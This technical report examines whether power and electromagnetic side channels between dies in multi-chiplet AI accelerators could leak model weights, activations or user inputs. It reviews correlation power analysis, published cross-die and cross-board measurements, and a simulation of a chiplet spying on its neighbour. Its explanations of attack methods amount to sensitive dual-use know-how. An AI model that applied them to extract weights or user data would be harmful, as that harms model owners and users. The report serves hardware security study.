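# Power and electromagnetic side channels in multi-chiplet AI accelerators, and whether they could leak model weights or activations

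## How chips in one package share power and reveal information

A side channel is an unintended physical effect of a computation that reveals something about its data. A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the values it handles, and that current produces an electromagnetic field, so someone who records either one over time may be able to work out the values. Security researchers have used side channels mostly to extract encryption keys. The secrets in an AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs neural networks, are a model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). Manufacturers increasingly build these accelerators from several pieces of silicon, called dies, that sit millimetres apart in one package and draw power through shared wiring. Does this arrangement let someone who controls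 one die, or someone outside the package, learn a model's weights or activations?

Power analysis dates from the 1990s. Kocher (1998) told a cryptography mailing list that the firm Cryptography Research had tried the method on many smartcards and found them all vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full account, *Differential Power Analysis*, in 1999, by which time they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

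### What the package contains and what its dies share

A chiplet is a small die built to be joined with others in one package. Designers turned to chiplets partly because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of any single die. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways to join several dies. A manufacturer can mount them on an organic substrate, which is like a miniature circuit board, but its wiring is coarse. The manufacturer can get denser wiring by adding an interposer, a layer beneath the dies that carries signals and power between them. A cheaper variant uses small silicon bridges, embedded in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange signals.

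A typical AI package has one or more compute dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a logic die, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Every stack needs a wide, short connection along the edge of a compute die, so the memory that holds the weights sits right next to the circuits that use them. Some processors also put their external links on a separate input/output die. Engineers call the side-by-side arrangement 2.5D and vertical stacking 3D.

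The firm assembling a multi-chiplet package may buy chiplets from several suppliers without any information about their internal designs, as Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues point out in *ToSHI*, a survey of security risks in such packages.

*Occamy* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research processor of the same name with two compute chiplets, each with its own memory stack, on a passive interposer (one with wires but no transistors). The wires between the compute chiplets are 8.8 millimetres long, and those to memory are less than 4.9 millimetres. The package has sixteen separate power supplies, called power domains, and three grounds. Each compute chiplet takes its core power from its own net and shares a main ground only with its memory stack. But the input/output circuits of both chiplets share a single ground, which is connected through the shielding of the link between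 them. This gives the dies a continuous metal connection even though their core supplies are separate. The dies also share the interposer and the circuit board.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) deals with large FPGAs (chips whose logic the customer can rewire) in which each region of logic has independent power delivery through the interposer to limit interference between regions. But engineers interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplets Add New Power Issues* described less separation. Marc Swinnen of the software firm Ansys said that the power meshes of the dies and the interposer connect at many hundreds or thousands of points, so nobody can calculate the voltage drop on one die in isolation. Tony Nguyen of Mixel, a chip design firm, named shared power rails as a source of noise coupling between chiplets and advised using separate power domains and local regulators. His advice suggests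 that not every package already has them, so whether two particular dies share a rail has to be checked for each package.

### How switching disturbs the supply

The power delivery network consists of the regulators, wiring and capacitors that supply current to the circuits. In an AI server, regulators near the processor convert 48 volts to about 0.6 to 0.8 volts. The current must be very large because the voltage is so low. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) cites projections of 2,000 amperes or more by 2028.

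Much of that current goes into charging tiny capacitances. A wire on a chip, together with the transistor gates attached to it, stores a little charge when it is at 1 and none when it is at 0. Raising the wire from 0 to 1 draws about $CV^2$ of energy from the supply, where $C$ is the capacitance and $V$ the supply voltage. Half of that energy turns to heat at once, and the other half turns to heat when the wire next falls to 0. A wire that keeps its value uses very little energy. The current at any moment therefore depends on how many wires are changing, and which wires change depends on the data.

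The regulator cannot supply this charge the instant a transistor needs it. Zahner and colleagues describe the network as a hierarchy of charge stores, ordered from largest and slowest to smallest and fastest: the regulator, large capacitors on the board, smaller capacitors, and the power and ground planes. When demand jumps, the voltage at the die briefly sags, which engineers call droop. Part of the droop comes from resistance in the wiring and is proportional to the current. The rest comes from inductance, which opposes changes in current and causes a voltage drop of $L \cdot dI/dt$.

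When a graphics processor goes from idle to full load, its current can rise by 2,000 amperes per microsecond, according to Zahner and colleagues. At that rate, an inductance of only 10 picohenries would lower the supply voltage by 20 millivolts. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical allowance for all supply noise as 10 per cent of the voltage, or 70 millivolts on a 0.7-volt supply.

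Designers keep within the allowance by setting a target impedance, which is the permitted droop divided by the largest expected step in current:

$$Z_{\text{target}} = \frac{\Delta V_{\text{droop}}}{\Delta I_{\text{step}}}$$

If designers permit the supply voltage to move 35 millivolts for a step of 1,000 amperes, the target impedance is 35 microohms. A data-dependent change in current of one ampere would then move the voltage by no more than 35 microvolts at frequencies where the network meets its target. Good power delivery is therefore a mild defence against eavesdropping, though nobody designs it for that purpose. The capacitors nearest a die also help, because they supply the charge for fast changes in current. Fast fluctuations therefore tend to stay close to the die that caused them, and mostly slower ones reach the regulator.

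Some of the disturbance reaches other dies. *ReVolt* (Sharma, Kanani and colleagues, 2026) models AI chiplets on one interposer, where a surge of current at one chiplet travels through the interposer's wiring and shifts the supply voltage at the others, so the droop at any one chiplet depends on what all of them are doing. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a threat to reliability and accuracy, and they are concerned with surges from whole chiplets starting heavy work. A single data value changes the current far less, and their model does not show whether that smaller change would also reach the other chiplets.

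Current also produces a magnetic field around its wire, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in any nearby loop of metal. In the near field, close to the source, the strength falls steeply with distance and varies considerably from spot to spot. In the far field, waves travel freely and weaken more gradually. For a signal at one gigahertz, the boundary is roughly five centimetres from the source, so every die in a package is well inside the near field of its neighbours. A small probe held over one block of circuits picks up mainly that block's currents, whereas a measurement of the supply combines the activity of the whole die. Kocher and colleagues remarked that a simple AM radio can detect strong signals from many cryptographic devices, so sensitive equipment is not always necessary.

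### Two ways to predict the signal

To get from a recording back to the data, an observer needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the data. The two standard models are both simple counts. One is the number of bits set to 1 in a value, known as its Hamming weight. The other is the number of bits that flip when a new value replaces an old one on the same wires, known as the Hamming distance. Suppose that the value 1011 arrives in a four-bit register:

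| Old value | New value | Bits set in the new value | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1011 | 3 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1011 | 3 | 4 |
| 0000 | 1011 | 3 | 3 |

Counting flipped bits reflects power use more closely than counting set bits, because wires draw current when they change, but it requires knowing the old value. The two counts are equal when the old value is all zeros, which happens on chips that clear their wires between transfers. Neither count alone identifies the value. For example, a four-bit value with three set bits could be 0111, 1011, 1101 or 1110.

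Brier, Clavier and Olivier's *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* models power as $W = aH + b$, where $W$ is the power, $H$ is the number of bits flipped, $a$ is a constant of the chip, and $b$ covers measurement noise and activity unrelated to the value in question. The model assumes that a rising bit uses as much power as a falling one and that all wires contribute equally. Neither assumption is strictly true, but on a wide variety of security chips Brier and colleagues often saw correlations of 60 to more than 90 per cent between the model and the measured power.

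### Correlation power analysis

A trace is one recording of the power or electromagnetic signal over time during a computation. Correlation power analysis tests statistically which guess at a secret best predicts a set of traces. The textbook example is recovering one byte of a key for AES, the most widely used encryption standard. AES first combines each byte of the message with a byte of the secret key, then replaces each result with an entry from a fixed, public table.

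A key byte has only 256 possible values. For each value, an observer who knows the messages can calculate what the table would have returned in every recorded encryption and count the set bits in each result. This gives 256 lists of predictions. The list for the correct key byte should correlate best with the power recorded at the moment of the lookup, because its predictions match the values the table actually returned, while those in the other lists are mostly wrong.

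The table makes the correct guess easier to distinguish from near misses. Brier and colleagues calculate that without the table, when the chip merely combines key and message, a guess with one wrong bit out of eight keeps three quarters of the correct guess's correlation. The table scrambles its input so thoroughly that such near misses generally lose this advantage. The observer can also test each byte separately, so a 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with $2^{128}$ for trying whole keys.

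How many traces this requires depends on the strength of the correlation. Wrong guesses also correlate with the traces a little, by luck. Kocher and colleagues observed that whatever is unrelated to a guess shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traces, so with $N$ traces the lucky correlations have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the true correlation $\rho$ to stand clear of them by some factor $k$, the observer needs

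$$\rho > \frac{k}{\sqrt{N}}, \quad \text{which means} \quad N > \frac{k^2}{\rho^2}.$$

The largest correlation among 255 wrong guesses will be around three times the typical size, so a factor of 4 is a reasonable choice. A correlation of 0.1 then requires about 1,600 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 requires about 160,000, a hundred times as many. The rule is rough and applies to weak correlations, which are likely when the signal has to cross from one die to another.

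The correlation depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the data-dependent signal relative to everything else in the trace. Distance alone does not necessarily lower this ratio. If the path between two dies weakens the data-dependent signal and the first die's other activity by the same factor, the correlation does not change. It drops once the noise added along the path or in the sensor exceeds the weakened signal from the first die.

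Parallel work on the same die also lowers the correlation between predicted and measured power. According to Brier and colleagues, an observer who can predict only $l$ of the $m$ bits that a chip handles at once keeps a fraction $\sqrt{l/m}$ of the correlation. They tested this by predicting four bits on a 32-bit chip and measured a correlation of 20 per cent, against a theoretical value of about 26 per cent. If a processor handled 10,000 independent values of equal size in the same clock cycle, predicting one of them would leave a hundredth of the correlation, and an attacker would need ten thousand times as many traces.

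### What could leak, and to whom

"Leaking a model" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest leak to imagine is the model's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Layers differ in how long they run and how much power they draw, so the structure may show in the broad shape of a power trace. Kocher and colleagues could similarly see all sixteen rounds of the DES cipher by eye in a single power trace from a smartcard. But the effect of one data bit was only about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that point in the trace, and they had to average thousands of traces to see it clearly.

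Weights are among the data bits. They stay the same from run to run, so an observer can accumulate evidence over many traces. To predict anything, though, the observer usually has to know what the weights were multiplied by, which means knowing or choosing the model's inputs. Recovery can be exact, with every weight found bit for bit, or approximate, with weights close enough that the copied model performs like the original. Approximate recovery might be enough for a thief.

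Activations change with every input. Unless an input is repeated, an observer may have only one trace, so averaging won't help. The inputs and outputs, such as a user's question or medical scan and the model's answer, are a separate secret. They belong more to the user than to the developer, and an observer might learn something about them, such as the topic of a question, without recovering any activation exactly.

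The observer's position matters just as much, and someone who controls another die in the package has the closest one. *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) considers a communication chiplet that either comes from an untrusted supplier or is sound until an attacker abuses its firmware or settings. Such an attacker needs no probe or physical access, but the die must have a circuit that can act as a sensor, and the attacker needs a way to process the readings or get them out.

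An observer who shares the power supply is further from the source of the signal. This could be another customer running code on the same device, or someone who controls a different chip on the same board. Di Natale and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of both on FPGAs. Before the signal reaches this observer, it passes through more of the power delivery network, including capacitors that absorb the fast fluctuations.

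The third observer is a person in the same room as the machine with a probe or an antenna, who can choose the equipment and where to place it, and may be able to open the case. Most of the published work on extracting secrets started from this position. Physical access is the main obstacle when a model runs in a guarded data centre, but if the model ships inside a consumer product, the attacker may own the device. A result from one of these positions does not carry over to the others without further evidence, because the signal path and the noise differ.

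### Why a covert channel is weaker evidence than it looks

Some experiments on neighbouring chips demonstrate a covert channel, a hidden link in which the sender deliberately creates the signal that the receiver reads. Because the sender cooperates, these experiments do not prove that one die can spy on another. Di Natale and colleagues list work on covert channels between dies among the earlier research on packages, and conclude that none of this research explicitly demonstrated one chiplet spying on another.

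A covert channel differs from a side channel in that the sender cooperates. A program can send a 1 by keeping an entire die busy and a 0 by letting it idle. It can hold each state as long as the receiver needs, repeat the message, add error correction, and agree on the timing with the receiver in advance. A die running a neural network does none of this. It handles each value once, for perhaps a billionth of a second, alongside thousands of others, and the receiver has to work with whatever difference that value makes.

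A working covert channel therefore proves that two dies are coupled and shows how fast and reliably a large, deliberate signal can cross between them, but it does not show that an attacker can read a secret. A failed attempt is in some ways more informative, because if a cooperating sender cannot get a message through to a given sensor, an ordinary computation is unlikely to leak through it. A successful one leaves open how much smaller the data-dependent signal is than the deliberate one. If it is a thousand times smaller and the noise at the sensor is the same, an attacker would need about a million times as many traces, by the inverse-square rule.

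## Measurements between real dies, chips and boards

Most experiments that measure one piece of silicon from another use FPGAs, because a researcher can configure one part of the chip as the victim and another as the sensor. Digital circuits run slightly slower when their supply voltage drops, so an FPGA's logic can detect a disturbance from elsewhere without a probe.

### Between dies in one package

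In *Reading Between the Dies*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2019) demonstrated the first covert channel between separate dies of an FPGA. They used five Xilinx FPGAs of the same model: one on a local board, two in Amazon's cloud and two in Huawei's. Each FPGA has three dies side by side on a passive silicon interposer, through which all three receive power. This layout is a reasonable physical stand-in for the compute dies of an AI package, although deployed accelerators draw far more current and run different workloads.

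The sender was thousands of small circuits on one die whose only function was to switch. The researchers turned them on and off to encode a message, and a receiver on another die sensed the resulting dips in supply voltage. With 4,000 of these circuits on the local board and 6,000 on the cloud boards, the receiver read more than 99.9 per cent of the bits correctly. The link ran at 488 kilobits per second on Amazon's FPGAs, 781 on Huawei's and about 1,170 on the local board. The best-known figure from this work, 4.6 megabits per second, comes only from the local board, where the researchers used 16,000 switching circuits and several signal levels instead of two. Accuracy in that setup peaked at 97.6 per cent.

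The disturbance was weaker when the sender and receiver were two dies apart than when they were neighbours, but accuracy still exceeded 99.9 per cent. That result covers only the other three boards, because the design software could not fit the two-dies-apart layout on Huawei's. Giechaskiel and colleagues think shared power distribution is the cause. If so, the separate power delivery for each region that *ChipletQuake* describes must be partial or absent in this model.

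The link's accuracy depended heavily on the size of the sender. It stayed above 97 per cent when the researchers halved the sender, but could fall to about 75 per cent when they cut it to a fifth, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. On the cloud boards, a fifth of the sender is still 1,200 circuits, all switching continuously for up to a microsecond per reading. A single weight in a neural network affects far fewer wires, and far more briefly, so by the inverse-square rule a receiver would need vastly more readings. Longer readings would not fully solve this. When the researchers lengthened each reading considerably on the local board, errors rose to about 1.1 per cent because slow changes in the chip's surroundings had time to flip bits.

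The sender cooperated throughout, and nobody recovered a secret. Giechaskiel and colleagues describe their subject as intentional leakage and mention spying on an unwitting victim only as something the same mechanism might allow. The link is still a threat if a malicious circuit or program on the victim's die already has access to the weights and only needs a way to send them out. Sending a billion eight-bit weights (8 gigabits) at 4.6 megabits per second would take about half an hour.

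Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, tested an attack without a cooperating sender. Their victim was an accelerator running a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network was binarised, so every weight was either −1 or +1. On an Amazon FPGA with three dies, they put the accelerator on one die and the sensor on another, and tried to reconstruct the image that the network was processing without using any knowledge of its weights.

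The reconstruction roughly resembled the original. After 6,000 runs on the same picture of a 6, the correlation between the two was 0.547, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With the sensor next to the accelerator on the same die, the correlation was 0.716. The method only separates the digit from its background, and two different digits would also correlate somewhat, since both have their strokes near the middle of the picture.

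The gap between the dies may not account for all the loss. In the cross-die test, the accelerator shared its die with some of Amazon's interface circuits, which use a lot of power, and Moini and colleagues believe these circuits had a modest effect. Distance within a single die also matters. On another FPGA, moving the accelerator to the opposite side of the die from the sensor lowered the correlation from 0.791 to 0.655, nearly as large a drop as in the cross-die test.

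Of the known experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of a spying chiplet, because a neural network that was not trying to communicate leaked something about its input to another die. But the conditions suited the attacker. The accelerator took in one pixel per clock cycle, so its power use followed the picture pixel by pixel, whereas a large AI accelerator handles thousands of values at once. The background pixels were zeros, which cause very little switching. In tests with the sensor on the victim's own chip, changing the background from 0 to 1, which is invisible to the eye, lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.62 on one board. Pictures of clothes came out as outlines without texture. The binary weights probably helped the attacker too. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) reports that such weights give particularly strong and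 distinct power signatures.

The attacker also needs the victim to process the same image many times. Moini and colleagues suggest that this happens with surveillance video, and they found that small random changes to the pixels between runs did limited harm to the attack. They leave open how a real attacker would know exactly when the accelerator starts on an image. They did not try to recover weights, which they leave to future work, so their paper gives no evidence that weights can leak from one die to another.

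Searches of the preprint literature found no case where an attacker on one die of a multi-die FPGA recovered an encryption key from another, though they could have missed a result published elsewhere. Di Natale and colleagues tested key recovery between chiplets only in simulation. Researchers have often attacked ciphers and neural networks on shared FPGAs, and one group has reconstructed audio, but an attacker and a victim who share an FPGA may well be on the same die.

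### Between chips on one board

Researchers have recovered keys from a separate chip, so the lack of a cross-die cipher attack is probably due more to a lack of attempts than to a physical barrier. *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level* (Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a board with two FPGAs. The smaller one encrypted data while the larger one sensed the supply voltage that they shared. Gnad's doctoral thesis, *Remote Attacks on FPGA Hardware* (2020), gives a fuller account of the experiment.

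The first victim was an AES circuit without any protection against power analysis. It was not built to leak its key, but for convenience it sent the other chip a signal when each encryption began. Gnad had already attacked the same AES design with the sensor on the same die, so comparing the two attacks shows how much the path between the chips weakens the signal. On one die, the correlation for the right key guess was about 0.2. The other two correlations in this table were calculated, rather than measured, from the number of traces the attack needed, using the inverse-square rule.

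| Position of the sensor | Traces before the right key guess stood out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same die as the AES circuit | about 500 | 0.2 |
| Other chip, small capacitors removed | about 20,000 | about 0.03 |
| Other chip, all capacitors in place | about 2,500,000 | about 0.003 |

The capacitors near the chips hindered the attack more than the move to another chip did. They raised the number of traces needed by a factor of 125, but they did not stop the attack. Two and a half million traces correspond to only 38 megabytes of encrypted data, which the AES circuit could process in about five seconds of continuous work. In the same-die experiment, the circuit took up less than 1 per cent of the FPGA's logic. So a victim much smaller than the senders used in covert channels can leak a key, provided that it repeats the same operation with the same secret millions of times and the attacker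 knows its inputs or outputs.

The second target was RSA, an older cipher that raises a number to a secret power in many steps. This circuit ran an extra multiplication at each step where the secret bit was 1. Schellenberg and colleagues could read the secret bits from small dips and rises in voltage as the multiplier started and stopped, even with all the capacitors in place. The key had only 224 bits, because the smaller FPGA had no room for one of realistic length. Gnad argues that longer keys are usually easier to read this way, since each multiplication takes longer and uses more power.

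RSA was much easier to attack than AES because its signals lasted longer. Each RSA multiplication took 224 clock cycles, or about nine microseconds, while an AES value was on its wires for a single cycle. The capacitors smooth out short signals far more than long ones. A neural network layer also runs for much longer than a single value is present, so a model's structure should be much easier to detect from another chip than a weight.

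These results may not apply to ordinary boards. The manufacturer designed this board for side-channel research, and the researchers added a small bridge so that the core circuits of both FPGAs would draw on the same supply. Gnad defends the change by arguing that industrial boards often share one supply among chips that need the same voltage. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), a survey, overstates the result when it describes the attack as working whenever two FPGAs on a board share a power supply, because the attack depended heavily on the capacitors and both chips ran at only 24 megahertz. In an AI server, another chip on the board may share only the higher-voltage supply that feeds the processor's regulators, so the signal would have to pass back through one regulator and perhaps forward through another.

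### Across voltage regulators

Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, in *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2025), tested whether a voltage regulator, which is meant to hold its output steady when its input varies, also removes signs of another chip's activity. A microcontroller ran AES repeatedly while a second board drew on the same power source through its own regulator. They measured the voltage at that regulator's output and recovered the complete AES key from 12,000 traces, each an average of several recordings.

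The victim did not cooperate, and the signal was still readable after passing through the shared source and the other board's regulator. However, the researchers read it with an oscilloscope, a laboratory instrument that records voltage over time. They did not show that a chip on that board could pick it up with its own circuits.

The paper describes the 12,000 traces as a twelvefold increase over measuring the victim's supply directly. But the direct key recovery used a different microcontroller, which gave noisier traces, so the regulator probably increases the number of traces an attacker needs by more than a factor of twelve.

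In another experiment, a neighbouring chip carried the signal out by radio. Sanjaya and colleagues connected the victim and a Bluetooth board to the same power supply and kept them about 50 centimetres apart, so that the power lines were the only significant link between them. The victim's encryption slightly altered the Bluetooth board's transmission, and a radio receiver 10 centimetres away picked up the changes. In the published results, the correct value stood out for two of the 16 key bytes. The victim's leak was again unintentional, but the researchers had altered the Bluetooth board to transmit a continuous, powerful signal, and an attacker could not count on finding a board that did this.

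The microcontroller results are harder to transfer to AI chips than the FPGA results. A simple microcontroller carries out roughly one instruction at a time, so the byte it is working on accounts for a large share of the changes in its power use. The leak also got weaker at lower supply voltages. Between 5 volts and 3 volts, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by nearly 4 decibels, so an attacker would need about 2.4 times as many traces. AI processors run at well under 1 volt, but they draw thousands of times more current than a microcontroller, so the trend may not hold for them.

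### Through a shared power supply unit

Separate boards in one computer usually share a power supply unit, the box that turns mains electricity into 12 volts. In *C3APSULe*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer showed that an FPGA can receive a message through this unit from another FPGA, a CPU or a GPU. The path is much longer than on a single board, because each FPGA board has its own regulator and capacitors between the 12-volt line and the chip.

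The effect at the sending end was easy to see. When a sending FPGA turned on all of its switching circuits, the voltage on the 12-volt line fell by about 18 millivolts. At the receiving end, the regulator kept the chip's own voltage so steady that straightforward measurements got only 53 per cent of the bits right in one test, hardly better than guessing. The researchers had to build a more elaborate receiver, which got more than 98 per cent right in the same test. They then tried four receiving boards with two power supply units from different manufacturers:

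| Sender | Bits received correctly | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Another FPGA | 79 to 100% | 0.1 to 6.1 |
| CPU | 70 to 97% | 0.1 to 6.1 |
| GPU | 70 to 100% | 0.03 to 2.0 |

The slowest GPU link took about half a minute per bit. The CPU and GPU links were slower in practice than the table suggests, because the listed speeds leave out the three seconds that the researchers waited after every change of load. With some combinations of boards and power supplies, every bit of the message arrived inverted. This is harmless when the two ends have agreed on a test message, but someone spying on an unknown signal would not know whether the bits were inverted.

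Every sender was transmitting deliberately, using heavy loads. To send with a GPU, the researchers ran a program designed to keep the whole processor fully busy, then stopped it. When the sender was a CPU in one computer, two of the receiving boards picked up nothing until about four program threads were running at full load, and the other two boards needed about seven. The signal that crossed the power supply unit was the difference between a busy processor and an idle one, so the experiment supports the idea that a neighbour could tell when a heavy job starts and stops. It gives no evidence that the neighbour could learn what values the job is handling. Even if a program already had the weights, sending a billion eight-bit weights over this channel at 6.1 bits per second would take about 42 years.

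## Simulations of leakage from one chiplet to another

The experiments on real dies never recovered a key from one die with a sensor on another. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale and colleagues attempted this in simulation, to see whether a chiplet built for wireless communication could pick up enough of its neighbour's activity to reveal a secret.

### A communication chiplet as a sensor

Most chiplets have no circuit for receiving faint signals from their surroundings. A communication chiplet has an antenna or a similar piece of metal, and may have the electronics to digitize what it receives. It also wouldn't arouse suspicion, because it has a legitimate place in the design. Di Natale and colleagues cite research on wireless links inside packages, including a study of multi-chip AI accelerators. The AI packages described earlier connect their dies with wires, so this threat mostly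 concerns possible future designs.

The attacker in this scenario controls the communication chiplet but cannot see the victim's internal signals or layout. The victim repeats the same operation many times. The attacker may know the inputs and may be able to tell roughly when each run begins from some outside event. Most side-channel research makes similar assumptions. An attacker targeting an AI accelerator could know some of the inputs by sending their own queries to the model, although a busy server may be processing other people's queries at the same time.

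The simulated victim is a small fragment of AES that combines an 8-bit input with an 8-bit key and looks up the result in the cipher's public table (the S-box). The circuit uses 130-nanometre technology, which dates from around 2001. Di Natale and colleagues calculated the current it would draw for each of the 256 possible inputs. They then tested all 256 possible keys against these currents, using the number of set bits as the leakage model, and the correct key stood out clearly. This test was only a baseline, since it had no second chiplet and the observer measured the victim's supply directly.

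Next, they calculated how much of this activity would reach a neighbouring chiplet, using a field solver, a program that computes the electric and magnetic fields around a three-dimensional arrangement of metal and insulator. The victim's power line was one millimetre long and 20 micrometres wide, with a metal ground plane beneath it. The second chiplet lay upside down above the line, separated from it by 20 micrometres of air in the published results. They tried two shapes of sensing metal on the second chiplet: a small square plate, and a line as long as the power line and directly above it.

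With both shapes, they could still identify the correct key from 256 traces.

This arrangement resembles two dies stacked face to face, whereas the compute dies in an AI package usually sit side by side. The wires between *Occamy*'s two compute chiplets are 8.8 millimetres long, over 400 times the simulated gap. The simulation is therefore mainly evidence about stacked packages, although the paper's title covers side-by-side ones too.

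The figure of 256 traces is a poor measure of how easy a real attack would be, because the simulated traces contain no noise. Running an input twice would produce the same trace, so the attacker has nothing more to collect after trying all 256 inputs. Schellenberg and colleagues needed about 2.5 million traces to attack AES from another chip because they had to find a weak signal in real noise, so the two figures are not comparable.

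Without noise, the strength of the signal doesn't matter either. If the coupling passed on only a millionth of the signal, every trace would shrink by the same factor, and the correct key would fit the traces just as well. The simulation therefore tested whether the path between the chiplets distorts the signal too much for the attack to work, but not whether the signal is strong enough to detect.

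### How the coupling changes the signal's shape

Two pieces of metal with an insulator between them form a capacitor, and current flows through a capacitor only while the voltage across it is changing. The signal on the plate above the victim's power line is therefore close to the rate of change of the line's voltage. If that voltage rises to a peak and falls back, the plate's signal is positive on the way up, zero at the peak and negative on the way down.

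Because of this distortion, Di Natale and colleagues could not easily find the key when they applied their original test directly to the plate's signal. The key stood out again after they roughly reversed the distortion, which is possible because a simple capacitor changes a signal in a predictable way.

The signal from the long sensing line was harder to interpret because the line picks up the magnetic field of the victim's current as well as the electric field, and the combination alters the signal in a more complicated way. The researchers made no correction in this case. The correct key was distinguishable only at the very end of the recording, when the table's output switched, because other effects obscured it earlier. The researchers already knew the key, so they could see which part of the recording revealed it. A real attacker would have to know which moment to use, because at other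 moments a wrong key might fit best.

Di Natale and colleagues conclude that a leakage model has to account for the signal's path between chiplets as well as the victim chiplet itself. The number of set bits may predict the current on the victim's own supply quite well but still poorly predict the signal that reaches a neighbouring chiplet.

### What the model leaves out

All of Di Natale and colleagues' results come from simulation, and they did not build or measure a chip. Yet they write in their abstract that they "experimentally assess" the feasibility of the attack, and in their conclusion that the study confirms its practicality. They are much more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that the coupling results "only prove that a signal leakage from the Vdd line is possible" (Vdd is the supply voltage) and urge caution about the leaked signal's strength and integrity.

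The most important omission is probably decoupling capacitors, which store charge close to the circuits. Much of the rapidly changing current would then circulate between the circuit and the nearest capacitor instead of flowing along the power line beneath the sensing metal. In the experiment by Schellenberg and colleagues, capacitors raised the number of traces needed by a factor of 125. The factor inside a package could be very different, because theirs were on the circuit board and, according to *ChipletQuake*, a capacitor's own inductance makes it ineffective above a certain frequency, which is higher for smaller capacitors. Capacitance on the die would probably do the most to suppress the high-frequency signals that cross a small gap most easily.

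The simplified geometry also makes the attack easier. All of the simulated victim's current flows through one line, with the sensing metal directly above it. A real chip distributes power through a mesh, so each wire carries only part of the current. Supply and return wires often run close together and carry current in opposite directions, so their magnetic fields largely cancel a short distance away. Real chips also have many more metal layers than the three in the model, and the layers above a wire would partly shield it.

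Di Natale and colleagues acknowledge that the sensing metal is unrealistic too. They modelled a plate and a line, whereas the threat they describe involves the antenna or contactless interface of a working communication chiplet. Such an interface is normally tuned to a particular frequency band and could miss any leakage outside it. The simulation therefore does little to test their central idea, that an attacker could misuse an existing communication part.

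The simplified materials could make the simulated signal too strong or too weak. Filling the gap with a typical insulator instead of air might increase the capacitance about threefold, which would strengthen the signal. Silicon between the two circuits would absorb some of the signal.

Two electrical simplifications also affect the simulated signal in opposite directions. The model treats the victim as a perfect source that sends all its current into the power line, whereas a real circuit has its own capacitance, which would absorb some of the fast changes and weaken the signal. The model also assumes a perfect supply at the other end of the line. A real connection has some inductance, so the line's voltage would vary more and the plate would pick up a stronger signal. This second effect could be substantial with the single thin wire that Di Natale and colleagues have in mind, but it should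 be much smaller in an AI package, where many connections carry the supply current in parallel.

The receiver in the model is just a 50-ohm resistor, a value that the researchers chose arbitrarily. A different input circuit might pick up a larger signal, so this choice may understate the leak. But the simulated resistor is also free of noise, which no real one is. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. The sensing plate is 50 micrometres across, so its capacitance to the power line is about one femtofarad ($10^{-15}$ farads). Suppose that the victim's activity moves the line's voltage by one millivolt in a tenth of a nanosecond. The current that reaches the plate is then

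$$I = C\,\frac{dV}{dt} \approx 10^{-15} \times \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-10}} = 10^{-8}\ \text{amperes},$$

which produces half a microvolt across the resistor. At room temperature, the random motion of electrons in that resistor produces about 50 microvolts of noise over the range of frequencies needed to follow such a fast change. The noise would be a hundred times larger than the signal, and an attacker would have to average around ten thousand recordings of each input just to make the two equal. The one-millivolt figure is only a guess, and a larger disturbance would narrow the gap. Still, the calculation shows that a path can exist in a noise-free model and be very hard to use in practice.

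Nothing else on the simulated victim is switching, an omission the researchers do not list. A complete AES circuit may process all 16 bytes at once. By the formula of Brier and colleagues, an attacker who predicted only one of those bytes would get a quarter of the correlation and would therefore need 16 times as many traces. An AI accelerator performs far more operations in parallel.

The older technology probably also helps the attacker. Circuits of the 130-nanometre generation typically run at about 1.2 volts, and a modern AI processor at roughly 0.7 volts. The energy a wire draws when its voltage rises is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so the lower voltage alone cuts that energy to about a third. Modern wires and transistors usually have less capacitance too, which reduces it further.

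### Models of covert channels between chiplets

Other researchers have modelled covert channels, where the sender cooperates. Mustafa and Köse (2023), in *Covert Communication Attacks in Chiplet-based 2.5-D Integration Systems*, describe one that runs through the power wiring of an interposer. One chiplet varies its power use, and another measures the resulting changes in its own supply voltage. Giechaskiel and colleagues had already measured a similar channel between FPGA dies. Mustafa and Köse add a mathematical model that predicts how strongly different pairs of chiplets affect each other, and they compare its predictions with simulations of an example system.

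Their approach builds on multi-port network theory, which treats the power wiring as a box with one connection for each load. They had used it before in *Modeling and Analysis of Switched-Capacitor Converters* (2021), where the loads were parts of a single chip with a voltage converter each. The central equation is

$$V_i = V_i^{(0)} - \sum_j R_{ij} I_j.$$

Here $V_i$ is the average voltage at load $i$, $V_i^{(0)}$ is the voltage it would have if no load drew any current, and $I_j$ is the current drawn by load $j$. $R_{ij}$ is the drop in load $i$'s voltage per ampere drawn by load $j$. When $i$ and $j$ are different loads, $R_{ij}$ comes from the wiring they share. In the example, $R_{ij}$ and $R_{ji}$ were essentially equal, so a load that could send to another could also receive from it.

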